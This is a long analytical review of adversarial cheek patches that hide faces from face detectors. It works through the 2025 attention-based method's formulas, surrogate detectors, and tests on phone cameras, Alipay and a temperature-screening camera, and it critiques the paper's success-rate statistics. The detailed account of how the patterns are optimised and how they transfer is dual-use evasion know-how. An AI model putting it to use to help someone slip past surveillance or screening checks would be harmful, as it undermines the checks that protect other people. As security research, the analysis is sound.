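The program also computes each pattern from photographs of a single tester. Ma and colleagues call their patches general because one pattern works on several detectors. They don't report how well a pattern computed for one person hides another person, which was a weakness of the 2019 attack on MTCNN.

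### How Grad-CAM computes an attention map

For each patched photograph, the program takes a surrogate's highest face score and uses Grad-CAM to compute a map of what contributed to it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed this method in *Grad-CAM* (2016), mainly to show which parts of a picture led a classifier to its label.

A layer of filters in a neural network produces many grids of numbers, called channels, and each channel responds to a different kind of detail. Grad-CAM gives every channel a weight, which is the average effect on the score of a small increase in the channel's values:

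α<sub>r</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>u,v</sub> ∂y/∂A<sub>r</sub>(u,v)

Here y is the face score, A<sub>r</sub>(u,v) is the value of channel r at position (u,v), and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The attention map H is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

H = ReLU(Σ<sub>r</sub> α<sub>r</sub>A<sub>r</sub>)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone.

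As an invented example, a layer has two channels and a grid of four cells. The first channel responds to eyes, with values of 5, 1, 0 and 0 and a weight of 0.2. The second responds to plain walls, with values of 0, 1, 4 and 2 and a weight of −0.1, because signs of a wall lower the face score. The weighted sums for the four cells are 1, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. Negative values are set to zero, so the map is 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with nearly all the attention on the cell with the eye.

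Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values to show only what raises the score. When they kept the negative values, the maps were less accurate at locating objects. The maps are also coarse. For VGG, a standard network, the map has just 14 × 14 cells, so it can show that the area around the eyes matters, but not which lines or shadows within it.

The program uses only the highest score, so each map explains a single candidate box. If the pattern lowers that box's score enough for another box to rank first, the program works on the new box in the next round.

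### Adding the three maps together

The surrogates are MTCNN, PyramidBox and FaceBoxes. Ma and colleagues chose MTCNN because researchers use it widely and FaceBoxes because it is small and efficient. PyramidBox is larger and slower, and they describe it as the winner of a 2018 competition on the WIDER FACE dataset.

For photograph i, the program adds the maps of the three detectors to make what the paper calls the Public Attention Heat Map:

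C<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> H<sub>i,j</sub>

where H<sub>i,j</sub> is the map from detector j. "Public" refers to the detectors, which anyone can download. The paper repeatedly describes C<sub>i</sub> as an average, but the formula is a sum and never divides by three. The published formula may simply omit a division that the program carries out. If it doesn't, the difference affects the loss.

Adding the maps also gives more influence to a detector whose map has larger values. If one map peaks at 0.9 and another at 0.1, their sum looks much like the first. The 2025 method was inspired by an attack on image classifiers, described in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020). That paper notes that the values vary a lot between models, and some of its losses rescale the maps for that reason. The formulas for Expectation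 over Attention don't include this rescaling.

### The attention loss on a four-pixel map

To measure how concentrated the attention is, the program subtracts the combined map's mean from every pixel, clips the results to between 0 and 1, and takes the norm, or overall size, of what remains. It averages this over the N photographs:

L<sub>att</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖clip(C<sub>i</sub> − mean(C<sub>i</sub>))‖

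Suppose a map has four pixels and all the attention is on the first, so its values are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and subtracting it gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Clipping sets the negative values to zero, which leaves a norm of 0.75. If every pixel is 0.25 instead, subtracting the mean leaves only zeros and the loss is 0.

The table adds three more maps. It uses the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

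| Attention map | After subtracting the mean and clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If the first pixel lies on the face and the fourth on the background, the first two maps describe very different situations but have the same loss, because the formula depends on how uneven the map is and not on where it peaks. *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (2022), which describes patterns for hiding objects, uses a loss that does distinguish between object and background, lowering attention on the first and raising it on the second.

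The fourth map has all its attention on one pixel but is fainter than the first. Its loss is lower than that of the third map, which has its attention spread over two pixels. So the program can reduce the loss by weakening the map without spreading the attention.

A faint map doesn't always mean a low face score. Selvaraju and colleagues compute Grad-CAM from the raw score, the logit, whereas Ma and colleagues define y as a probability. For a probability s that comes from a logit z through the usual S-shaped function, the gradients are related by

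∂s/∂A = s(1 − s) ∂z/∂A

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the detector gives the face a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 at 0.99, which makes the map about 25 times fainter, all else equal. A very confident detection could therefore have a low attention loss, so you can't tell from the loss alone whether the attack has worked.

The missing division by three matters because values above 1 are clipped to 1. Suppose each detector's map has four pixels, with a value of 0.8 at the first and 0 at the others. In the average map, the first pixel is 0.8 and the mean is 0.2, so the loss is 0.6. In the sum, the first pixel is 2.4 and the mean is 0.6, which leaves 1.8, and clipping reduces that to 1. If a better pattern lowers each detector's first pixel to 0.6, the loss from the average map falls to 0.45. The sum leaves 1.35, which is still clipped to 1, so the program can't use the loss to tell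 that the pattern improved.

The total loss adds the total variation term from the 2019 attack, which keeps the pattern smooth:

L = L<sub>att</sub> + γ TV

The number γ sets the weight given to smoothness. The program updates the pattern with MI-FGSM, the momentum method. The first steps each change a pixel by 60 of 255 brightness levels, enough to turn black into white in five steps, and the step size shrinks to one level by the end.

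### Whether the method avoids the limits of gradients

Ma and colleagues say that their patches transfer well partly because they generate them from attention maps "rather than gradients".

However, the calculation uses gradients twice. Each channel weight α<sub>r</sub> in Grad-CAM is an average of gradients of the face score. MI-FGSM then uses the gradient of the total loss with respect to every pixel of the pattern, which the program can compute only by backpropagating through the surrogates. Chen and colleagues write explicitly that their own attack can use any kind of attention map, as long as they can compute its gradient with respect to the image.

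Like earlier attacks, this one follows a gradient, but it uses the gradient of a measure of uneven attention instead of the face score. This change could still improve transfer, but the paper's objections to gradients don't explain why it would.

The objection that gradients follow the boundaries of one model also applies to Grad-CAM's weights. Selvaraju and colleagues describe these weights as a partial linearisation of the network, meaning a straight-line approximation that holds near the current image. A patch can change only the area it covers, whichever loss the program uses, so it can't disturb irrelevant parts of the image outside that area.

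Spreading attention also may not hide a face. Selvaraju and colleagues discuss a simple type of classifier whose score equals the average of the attention map before negative values are removed. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) both average 0.25, so they correspond to the same score. Merely spreading the attention evenly would not change such a classifier's score, which would fall only if the map's average fell.

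Face detectors work differently, because they score each box mainly on the features in and around it. A patch on the cheeks also has little effect on the features of a distant wall. The program can therefore probably even out the map most easily by lowering the high values on the face, which would tend to lower the face score too. If so, the new objective has much the same effect as the old one, but less directly.

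### Evidence that attention is a useful target

The main argument for attacking attention is that different models have similar attention maps for the same picture, so a pattern that disrupts one model's map may disrupt another's. Chen and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They used one network, ResNet-50, to compute faint changes to pictures, then measured how often the altered pictures fooled seven other networks. The table shows their results averaged over those seven.

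| What the attack tried to reduce | Average success on other models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the correct label (PGD, a standard attack) | 44% |
| Size of the correct label's attention map | 48% |
| Likeness to the original attention map | 48% |
| Correct label's map minus the runner-up's | 38% |
| Correct label's map relative to the runner-up's | 54% |
| The relative measure and confidence in the correct label together | 57% |

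The methods in the second and third rows are closest to Expectation over Attention, and they improved on the standard attack by only four percentage points. Another attention loss did worse than the standard attack. The larger gains came from comparing the correct label's map with the second most likely label's, but a detector that detects only faces has no second kind of object to compare.

The best result came from attacking attention and confidence together. Ma and colleagues' total loss has no term for the face score, and they don't report whether adding one would have helped. They also don't report a version that uses the same photographs and surrogates but lowers the face scores directly. Comparing that version with their attack would show how much the attention loss contributes. Their comparisons with the 2019 and 2021 attacks don't show this, because those attacks differ in other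 ways too.

An earlier physical attack had used an attention loss too. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) computed camouflage for cars in a driving simulator and also aimed to spread attention evenly over the image. They expected models to share attention patterns partly because different people's brains respond similarly to the same stimulus. The analogy is loose, and test results like those in the table are better evidence.

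Their loss looks for connected regions of the map where every pixel exceeds a set value:

L<sub>d</sub> = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> G<sub>k</sub> / (N − N<sub>k</sub>)

K is the number of such regions, G<sub>k</sub> is the sum of the values in region k, N<sub>k</sub> is its number of pixels, and N is the number of pixels in the whole map. On a map of 100 pixels, one region of 20 pixels with a sum of 16 gives 16/(100 − 20), or 0.20. Two regions of five pixels, each with a sum of 3, give about 0.03. The loss is therefore lower when a large bright area is broken into small, weak ones, whereas the 2025 loss does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

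*SentiNet* (2018) provides some evidence that attention is linked to a model's output. It describes patches that made a classifier report a toaster. When the researchers altered these patches to reduce their Grad-CAM values, the patches fooled the classifier less often, apparently because the changes also reduced the evidence for a toaster. A pattern that weakens the attention map for "face" could similarly make a detector less confident.

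Before-and-after maps are weaker evidence, because dispersed attention may be a consequence of a successful attack and not the reason for it. Ma and colleagues show attention concentrated on a bare face and diverted from a patched one, and conclude that the patches work by diverting it. But *FCA* (2021), a study of vehicle camouflage, also found that attention had dispersed, even though it used Grad-CAM only afterwards, to interpret the attack. Its map came from a separate image classifier, not from the attacked detectors.

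A patch can also change a model's output when the attention map peaks elsewhere. *IAP* (2025) tested barely visible patches on image classifiers. Among the pictures where the attack succeeded, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in 53.7% for ResNet-50 and in more than 70% for each of the other networks. The peak is therefore a poor guide to where a patch is, though the rest of the map may still have changed.

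Attacking attention doesn't guarantee transfer either. The 2022 attack that separates object from background outperformed the methods it was compared with, but some detectors, including YOLOv5, remained hard to fool.

### What the second and third surrogates added

Ma and colleagues report gains at 60 centimetres of 40% from adding PyramidBox and 12% from adding FaceBoxes, but they do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

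They give a success rate of 97.5% for the full method at that distance. If this was also the result with three surrogates in the ablation, the two readings imply:

| Surrogates | If the gains are percentage points | If the gains are relative |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 45.5% | about 62% |
| MTCNN and PyramidBox | 85.5% | about 87% |
| All three | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Both sets of figures are possible. They differ most for the attack computed from MTCNN alone, which hides the face in fewer than half of the photographs on one reading and in more than three fifths on the other.

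Some of the gain from adding surrogates could come from how the maps are combined and not from the variety of detectors. If the program adds the maps without averaging them, each extra surrogate increases the values in the combined map. This gives the attention loss more weight relative to smoothness, unless the researchers also adjust γ. Each surrogate also adds eight maps to every round, one per photograph, which is why the researchers stopped at three.

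### Patch size, position and colour

The standard attack uses a 5 by 6 centimetre patch on each cheek, a size and position that Ma and colleagues took from Kaziakhmedov and colleagues. They then varied the size and position and measured the average confidence of detectors that weren't used to compute the pattern. Lower confidence means a more effective patch, but it isn't a success rate, because the face may still score above the threshold for detection.

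The 2025 paper compares patches 3, 4 and 5 centimetres wide on three detectors, RetinaFace, YOLO8Face and CenterFace. The effect weakens rapidly on all three as the patches get smaller. The paper concludes that 5 centimetres is the smallest width that still has a strong effect, although it tests no widths between 4 and 5.

A smaller patch could work less well for at least two reasons: it covers less skin, and it has less room for the pattern. If the shape stays the same, a patch 3 centimetres wide has 36% of the area of one 5 centimetres wide. The researchers don't describe trying random patches of each size in this test, so it can't separate the two effects. Elsewhere they report that ten kinds of random patch failed to hide a face, which suggests that covering the cheeks is not enough by itself.

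To test position, the researchers compared the standard placement with patches shifted outwards and downwards, again on three detectors and in bright light. None of the patches covered the eyes, nose or mouth. Placements nearer the eyes generally lowered confidence more than those nearer the mouth. In the Facebook test, covering the mouth had lowered detection more than covering the eyes. The two findings are compatible, because covering a feature is different from putting a computed pattern beside it. The position test used only 20 images, and the paper does not specify whether the researchers recomputed the pattern for each placement. If they only moved a pattern computed for the standard position, the test was biased towards that position.

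Coloured patches were less effective than black-and-white ones against RetinaFace in both bright and dark conditions, even though a program that can choose colours has more patterns available, including every grey one. Ma and colleagues suggest that a coloured pattern's effect depends partly on its colours, which change with the light and the camera. Colour also triples the number of values to compute. The starting point may also have contributed to the difference, because the coloured patterns started from a random colour and the black-and-white ones from black.

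### Making the patch resemble a chosen picture

Patches of this size are conspicuous, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people may notice them. They therefore tested an extra loss that keeps the pattern close to a chosen picture:

L<sub>h</sub> = ‖(θ(1 − T<sub>0</sub>) + 1) ⊙ (T − T<sub>0</sub>)‖²

T<sub>0</sub> is the chosen picture, T is the pattern, and ⊙ means that the program multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The total loss becomes

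L = L<sub>att</sub> + γ TV + β L<sub>h</sub>

where β sets how much the resemblance counts.

The first bracket increases the penalty for changing dark parts of the picture. Suppose θ is 8, black is 0 and white is 1. A white pixel then has a weight of 1 and a black pixel has a weight of 9. Changing the white pixel by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, while the same change to the black pixel adds 0.9², or 0.81. For a dark drawing on a white background, the program will therefore mostly change the background.

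The formula is adapted from one used for the 2021 car camouflage. Wang and colleagues gave the extra weight to the picture's edges, because people rely heavily on shapes to recognise things. Weighting dark pixels has a similar effect for line drawings, but not for a picture with pale shapes on a dark background.

Ma and colleagues tried the extra loss on cheek patches and on a patterned medical mask, with Yoloface as the target, and report that it lowered the success rate only slightly. The mask test is harder to interpret than the cheek-patch test because the mask covers the nose and mouth, and they don't describe a control in which the tester wore a mask printed with the original picture. They also call the result more "imperceptible", but don't report testing whether people noticed it.

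## The 2025 tests on phones, Alipay, B612 and a surveillance camera

Ma and colleagues tested their printed patches on eight commercial products: the camera apps of four phones, the Windows 10 camera app on a laptop, the beauty app B612, the payment app Alipay, and a surveillance camera that also takes people's temperatures. They then measured the effect on eight open detectors that had not been used to compute the pattern. They show pictures of typical outcomes for the products, but report measured rates or scores only for the open detectors.

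Few researchers test commercial products. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes an attack on face recognition that displays its pattern on a phone screen, and notes that evaluations of such attacks rarely include commercial cameras with undisclosed software. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to stop systems from identifying faces, calls transfer to unknown commercial systems a central challenge for attackers who cannot query them.

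### Seventeen people and three conditions

Seventeen volunteers took part, with approval from a review committee at the researchers' institute. On each target, Ma and colleagues compared a bare face with one wearing random patches and one wearing adversarial patches. The bare face controls for ordinary misses, and the random patches control for the effect of covering skin.

The researchers made ten kinds of random patch, each with a different texture, and report that none of them hid a face. In the 2019 experiment with universal patches, by contrast, unoptimised noise reduced the number of detections by a quarter on the easiest photographs. The results probably differ for two reasons. The random patches of 2025 sat on the cheeks and left the eyes, nose and mouth uncovered, which is why Ma and colleagues say the patches failed. The 2019 experiment also used a confidence threshold of 0.99,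 so a small drop in a face's score was enough for the detector to miss it.

Random textures may still be too weak a control, because fine detail tends to blur into grey when software shrinks the picture. A bold, unoptimised pattern would be a stricter comparison, such as the adversarial patch turned upside down, which would keep the same contrast and large dark and pale areas.

To keep the tests black-box, Ma and colleagues did not look up any product's model or camera settings. They also computed the patterns from photographs taken with a camera they did not attack.

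### How each product responded

The table lists what happened when a tester wore the adversarial patches. With a bare face or random patches, every product found the face.

| Target | Visible sign of the failure | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Camera apps of the Samsung S10 5G, iPhone XR, Redmi K20 Pro and Vivo X21 | No box around the face | The app cannot use the face to adjust the picture |
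| Windows 10 camera app | No box around the face | The app does not adjust the brightness to suit the face |
| B612 | No retouching, although the beauty function was on | The face looks as it does with the function off |
| Alipay | The message "no face detected" | The payment cannot go ahead |
| Temperature-screening camera | No detection, and the infrared sensor does not operate | The camera takes no temperature |

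The researchers tested the phones in portrait mode, in which the app searches for faces and marks each one with a box. They varied the distance, angle and light, and some testers wore glasses or hats. The size, shape and colour of the hat made no difference.

Missing a face does little harm in a camera app. Microsoft's *Effects for analyzing camera frames*, a guide for Windows developers, says that face detection can improve exposure and focus on the most important face in the scene. If the app misses the face, the picture may be slightly worse, but the camera still takes it and anyone who sees it can recognise the wearer. The file's owner can also run another detector on it later.

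B612 is a photo and video app that smooths skin and reshapes faces. Ma and colleagues photographed a bare face, a face with random patches and a face with adversarial patches, each with the beauty function off and then on. The function visibly changed the first two but not the face with adversarial patches. On its own, missing retouching is weaker evidence of a detector failure than a missing box, because the app could find a face and then fail at a later step, such as locating the eyes and mouth it needs to reshape the face.

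The surveillance camera is the only target where going undetected might help someone avoid a check. Many public buildings installed cameras like it during the COVID-19 pandemic to screen visitors for fever. In the one Ma and colleagues tested, the infrared sensor stopped working when the detector found no face, so a visitor with a fever could pass without a reading. But a gate that opens only after a normal reading would stay shut, and an attendant would see the patches and the missing temperature.

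### Alipay's three messages

Alipay displayed a different message in each condition. With a bare face, it prompted the tester to blink, which is a liveness check. With random patches, it prompted the tester to adjust the angle of the face. With adversarial patches, it displayed a message that no face was detected.

The second message shows that the random patches also disrupted the process. Ma and colleagues attribute the message to the patches covering part of the face. The app apparently found the face but did not accept the view of it, so the tester got no further in the attempt they show. For someone trying to pay, the two kinds of patch therefore had much the same result, except that the adversarial patches stopped the process at an earlier step.

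It is less certain that the detector itself caused the third message. Ma and colleagues point out that commercial systems often add a module that rejects poor pictures of faces, and they expect such modules to make their attack more effective. If Alipay has one, "no face detected" could mean that the detector found nothing, or that it found a face and a later module rejected it. The face-unlocking code from the Android Open Source Project (2018) reports these cases separately, with one message for "no face was detected" and others for a face that is obscured by an object or turned too far. An outsider can't tell whether Alipay's messages separate the cases in the same way, though its different response to the random patches suggests that it makes some such distinction.

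Whichever module produced the message, Alipay refused the payment. The wearer could not pay with their own face, and the adversarial patches did not let anyone pay from another person's account.

### The remark about phone unlocking

Ma and colleagues write, in discussing their method's limits, that they could "successfully subvert the unlocking functions" of the three Android phones, but not of the iPhone, which senses depth. They give no pictures, number of attempts or description of what happened. A reader could take the quoted phrase to mean that the patches unlocked the phones.

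Hiding a face from the detector would normally keep a phone locked. According to *Face authentication HIDL*, an Android Open Source Project guide for phone manufacturers, the phone sends messages to help the user present a usable face until it accepts the face or returns an error. The project's code includes "no face was detected" among these messages, and the phone should then tell the user to point the sensor at a face. If that doesn't help, the request times out, generally after about 30 seconds. The owner can still unlock the phone with a PIN, pattern or password.

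People wearing the patches therefore most likely could not unlock the phones with their own faces. This is an inference, and it could be wrong because manufacturers write their own face-unlocking software for Android and the three phones may not follow the standard design exactly.

Getting into someone else's phone would take a different kind of attack. *Face De-Identification* describes one called AT3D, in which the attacker wears a 3D-printed surface with a computed texture on their face. In physical tests, AT3D got past two mobile systems, two access control systems and four commercial services that check for fake faces.

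### What the pictures can support

Ma and colleagues call the phone pictures representative and say the results were consistent across testers and conditions. The pictures show that the patches can hide a face from each product in some conditions where random patches do not. But the paper doesn't give the number of attempts or failures for any product, so the success rate is unknown and may differ between phones.

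Some of the eight products may also share a detector, since Sun and colleagues had found a single face detection model in 77 Android apps. If two of the phones ran the same supplier's detector, success on the second would add little evidence that the pattern transfers. Nobody can check whether they did without access to the software.

The 2021 paper had already claimed success against phone cameras, payment software and beauty apps. The 2025 pictures strengthen that claim because each is shown beside a bare face and a random patch tested on the same product. The tests on open detectors provide better evidence of the size of the effect.

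### Success rates on Light-DSFD and Yoloface

To compare their attack with earlier attacks on the open detectors Light-DSFD and Yoloface, Ma and colleagues took 200 photographs at each of three distances (30, 60 and 90 centimetres), varying the time of day and the viewpoint. The attack success rate is the share of these photographs in which the detector finds no face.

The highest reported attack success rate is 97.5%, at 60 centimetres, which corresponds to the detector missing the face in 195 of 200 photographs.

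The new patches did better than both earlier attacks at every distance, but Kaziakhmedov and colleagues had designed theirs only for MTCNN, which is neither of the targets here. The 2021 attack is a fairer comparison because, like the new patches, it was meant for detectors that the attacker cannot inspect.

If a detector missed 4% of faces with random patches, for example, the pattern itself would account for only 93.5 of the 97.5 percentage points. Ma and colleagues show examples in which both detectors find bare faces and faces with random patches, but they give no detection rates for either kind of face. The correction for such misses is probably small, because detectors rarely miss a large, clear face less than a metre away.

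### Counting frames in four videos

Photographs capture single moments, so the researchers also recorded video while the wearer turned their head, changed expression and moved. Three videos, one at each distance, show a person wearing the patches. A fourth, recorded at all three distances, shows the person without them. The researchers ran a detector on every frame.

| Video | Frames | Frames with no face detected | Share |
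|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, 30 cm | 575 | 572 | 99.5% |
| Patches, 60 cm | 645 | 634 | 98.3% |
| Patches, 90 cm | 352 | 333 | 94.6% |
| No patches, all three distances | 647 | 0 | 0% |

This is the study's clearest comparison between patched and bare faces, because the detector, the lighting and the threshold stayed the same. The detector found the bare face in every frame and the patched face in 33 of 1,572. Ma and colleagues say they set the threshold to match a typical commercial system, but they don't give its value or name the detector. The study also has no video with random patches.

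The patches worked better when the wearer turned away from the camera than when they faced it. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the detector being better at finding faces from the front. Facial expressions made little difference because most did not move the patches. Some unusual expressions may have made the face harder to detect.

A video system can keep track of a face even if its detector misses it in most frames. In the bystander-blurring system described by Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, the phone keeps a face in memory for about 30 frames after each detection. At 90 centimetres, the patches worked in almost 95% of frames, and the detector found the face in 19 of 352, or about one in 19. If those detections were evenly spaced, such a system would never lose the face.

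If the detections instead came at random, the chance of going 30 frames in a row without one would be

P = (share of frames with no face detected)<sup>30</sup>

This gives about 85% at 30 centimetres, 60% at 60 centimetres and 19% at 90 centimetres. Real detections tend to cluster, for instance while the wearer looks straight at the camera, so the true chances are probably higher. Ma and colleagues don't report how the detections were spread over the videos. Even the video in which the patches worked best would have given at least three clear frames to a camera that needs only one to log a face.

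### Six newer detectors

The three surrogates date from 2016 to 2018, and a pattern computed on them might work only on detectors of that generation. Ma and colleagues therefore tested six other detectors: RetinaFace, CenterFace, YOLO8Face, SCRFD, DBFace and UltraFace. The papers on RetinaFace and CenterFace appeared in 2020, and the paper on SCRFD appeared in 2022.

The researchers photographed testers at 30, 60 and 90 centimetres, in light of at least 100 lux and in near-darkness of at most 10 lux. The dim room in which Yamada and colleagues had tested the Privacy Visor was brighter than this near-darkness, at 67.5 lux. The researchers took 50 photographs at each combination of distance and light. The testers turned and tilted their heads in a standard set of poses, always with their eyes visible. The researchers then compared each detector's confidence with and without the adversarial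 patches.

RetinaFace was the best of the six at finding bare faces, but the patches still greatly lowered its confidence. The other results depended on the light. YOLO8Face and DBFace showed some resistance to the patches in good light but not in the dark. The patches worked well against UltraFace in good light. In the dark, UltraFace could not find even bare faces, so the patches' effect on it could not be measured.

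Confidence was usually lower in the dark, whether or not the tester wore a patch, and UltraFace is an extreme case. The darkness probably contributed when YOLO8Face and DBFace "failed" in the dark. Ma and colleagues write that low confidence on a patched face in the dark means easier evasion. That is true for the wearer, but it does not mean that the pattern itself works better in the dark. They also warn that very poor lighting could make the patches ineffective, presumably because the camera no longer captures the pattern clearly.

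The paper describes the test on the six detectors as evidence of a "high success rate", but average confidence does not show how many faces fell below the threshold. An average score of 0.5 could come from 50 photographs that all score close to 0.5, or from 25 that score 0.9 and 25 that score 0.1.

Distance also affected the detectors differently. In good light, CenterFace, YOLO8Face and SCRFD detected the patched face with steadily higher confidence as it moved further away. For RetinaFace, DBFace and UltraFace, confidence was lowest at 60 centimetres and rose again at 90. The researchers suggest that the camera captures less of the pattern from further away, and that some detectors lose more of the pattern when they shrink the picture. At 90 centimetres, a patch covers a ninth of the area in the picture that it does at 30. The videos fit this explanation, since the detector found the patched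 face most often at 90 centimetres. But it doesn't explain why three detectors had lower confidence at 60 centimetres than at 30, where the pattern is clearest.

None of these measurements goes beyond 90 centimetres. That covers selfies, laptop use and face payments, but most surveillance cameras film people from further away. Ma and colleagues tested the temperature-screening camera with the same settings as the other products, so that test was probably also done at close range. They acknowledge that the patches could fail at long distances.

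### Old phones, visible patches and one pattern per person

All four phones went on sale in 2018 or 2019. The journal received the first version of the paper in October 2023 and a revised version in June 2025, so the phones were several years old when it appeared. Their detectors may have been newer, because a manufacturer can replace a detector in a software update, and B612 and Alipay update separately from the phone. Ma and colleagues don't give the versions of the apps or the phones' software, so someone who repeated the test on the same model of phone might be testing a different detector.

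The evidence about phones sold today is indirect. The results on RetinaFace and SCRFD suggest that the weakness persisted in detectors developed after 2018. But the results on YOLO8Face suggest that some newer designs resist the patches better, at least in good light. The researchers did not test YOLOv12n-face, the detector that Al Aaraj and Markopoulou chose in 2025 for a recent Google phone.

The patches are also easy to see. Ma and colleagues write that a patch must be much smaller than a face to escape other people's notice, but the two they tested together cover 60 square centimetres of the cheeks. They say they are mainly concerned with settings without human staff, and they suggest disguising a patch as the kind of QR code that shops use in advertising. Visibility matters less when a person uses Alipay at home, where nobody else need be present, than at an entrance with temperature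 screening, which often has a guard.

Each pattern is specific to its wearer, so the consistent results across 17 people don't show that a stranger could print one of the volunteers' patterns and go undetected. Ma and colleagues don't report trying one volunteer's patch on another.

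## How tests on commercial products count success

Commercial products usually show no scores, so evaluators have to infer whether the detector missed the face from a box, a prompt or a filter. They then have to decide how to add up the results.

### What the screen shows

A missing box is the most direct sign that an attack worked, but an app may draw a box only after its detector has found the face in several frames in a row, so a face found in every other frame would never get one. Conversely, a box can stay on the screen after the detector has lost the face if a second model follows the face between detections, as in the BlazeFace design. A box can also surround the patch instead of the face, so evaluators need to record where each box is. This was possible in the 2016 test on Facebook because the web page contained the boxes' positions.

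Prompts are harder to interpret, because several modules may share one message. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how many face recognition systems check picture quality in a separate stage. Alipay's "no face detected" message could have come from such a stage. For example, a detector might give a face a score of 0.85, well above its threshold, but the app would still reject the picture if the quality module rated it 0.3 against a minimum of 0.5.

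An evaluator can learn what a message might mean by trying to trigger it in other ways. They can point the camera at an empty wall, a bare face in poor light, and a face with plain paper on the cheeks. If the paper also produces "no face detected", the evaluator can't tell from the message whether the app missed the face or rejected it. If only the empty wall produces it, a detector failure becomes more likely but not certain, since the quality module might treat a patterned patch differently from plain paper.

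When testing an attack on a beauty filter, someone has to judge whether the app changed the picture. Light smoothing is easy to miss, and a person who knows which patch the tester wore may see what they expect. It would be fairer to hide the cheeks, shuffle the pictures, and have them judged by people who don't know the conditions. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel wouldn't show whether the app changed them, because Biton and colleagues found that most pixels differ between two photographs of an unchanged scene.

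### Measures that can disagree

Wang and colleagues list the measures that researchers use for physical attacks on face recognition, including the attack success rate, the similarity between feature vectors, the number of queries and the average confidence. None of these shows how uncertain a result is. A success rate also depends on whether researchers count photographs, video frames, attempts or people.

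In this invented example, five people wear patch A and then patch B, and a camera records 100 frames of each person with each patch. The detector reports a face when the score reaches 0.5, and the people's bare faces score 0.95 on average. With patch A, it detects each person in five of the 100 frames, scoring them 0.65 in those frames and 0.45 in the rest. With patch B, it misses three of the people in every frame, scoring them 0.05, and detects the other two in every frame, scoring them 0.90.

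| Measure | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector finds no face | 95% | 60% |
| People hidden in at least one frame | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| People hidden in every frame | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fall in average confidence | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Patch A looks better on the first two measures and patch B on the last two. A camera that logs a face after a single detection would log all five people with patch A and only two with patch B. The share of frames is more useful for a phone that adjusts the picture when someone presses the shutter, and patch A does better on that measure.

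Retries can inflate a rate as well. If a patch works in 40% of attempts and the tester may try three times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.78

provided the attempts are independent. A paper that counted people and not attempts would then report about 78%.

### What 195 successes in 200 photographs support

Ma and colleagues report a best result of 97.5% against an open detector (195 of 200 photographs). Another 200 photographs would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that about 95 of 100 repeated tests would give a range containing the true rate.

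The Wilson interval is a common choice when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. For a measured rate p from n independent trials, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.975 and n = 200, the middle of the interval is 96.6% and the margin is 2.3 points, so the interval runs from about 94.3% to 98.9%. In other words, the detector might find the patched face in as few as one photograph in 90 or as many as one in 17.

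A simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 95.3% to 99.7%, which is too optimistic at the lower end. The formula is unusable when every trial succeeds, because its margin is then zero. If a patch succeeds in all 10 attempts on a phone, the formula gives exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%, so the patch could still fail more than a quarter of the time.

The 97.5% is also the highest of six results, since Ma and colleagues tested two detectors at three distances. If the true rate were 95% in all six tests and the tests were independent, the best result would average about 97% by chance. The Wilson interval does not account for picking the best result.

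### Why more photographs of the same people add less

The calculation assumes that each photograph is an independent trial. Photographs of one person share a face shape, a skin tone and usually a single printed patch, so if the patch fails in one picture it is more likely to fail in the next. A standard correction estimates how many independent photographs would be equally informative:

n<sub>effective</sub> = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

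Here m is the number of photographs per person, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person, which ranges from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (all of a person's photographs give the same result).

If the 200 photographs showed ten people, 20 times each, with a ρ of 0.2, they would be equivalent to only about 42 independent photographs, and the interval would widen to 87–99.5%. Taking ten photographs each of 20 people would raise the effective number to 71.

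The value of ρ here is invented, and readers can estimate the real one only if the researchers publish the results for each person. The same 97.5% success rate could come from five failures spread over five people, which would suggest that the patch fails occasionally for anyone. It could also come from five failures with one person, which would mean that the patch failed in a quarter of that person's photographs and never for the other nine people.

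Video frames of one wearer are weak evidence of how a patch works across people, because they all show the same face. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so 600 frames may contain only a few separate tests of pose and expression.

### What a sound test would need

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, object to success rates taken from video frames for a different reason. Pose, clothing, light and the position of the patch vary between recordings, so two patches are rarely tested under the same conditions. To test their patches, which are meant to hide whole people, they displayed each one on a digital screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled light, so every patch appeared in exactly the same place. They repeated this at distances from two to nine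 metres and from several angles.

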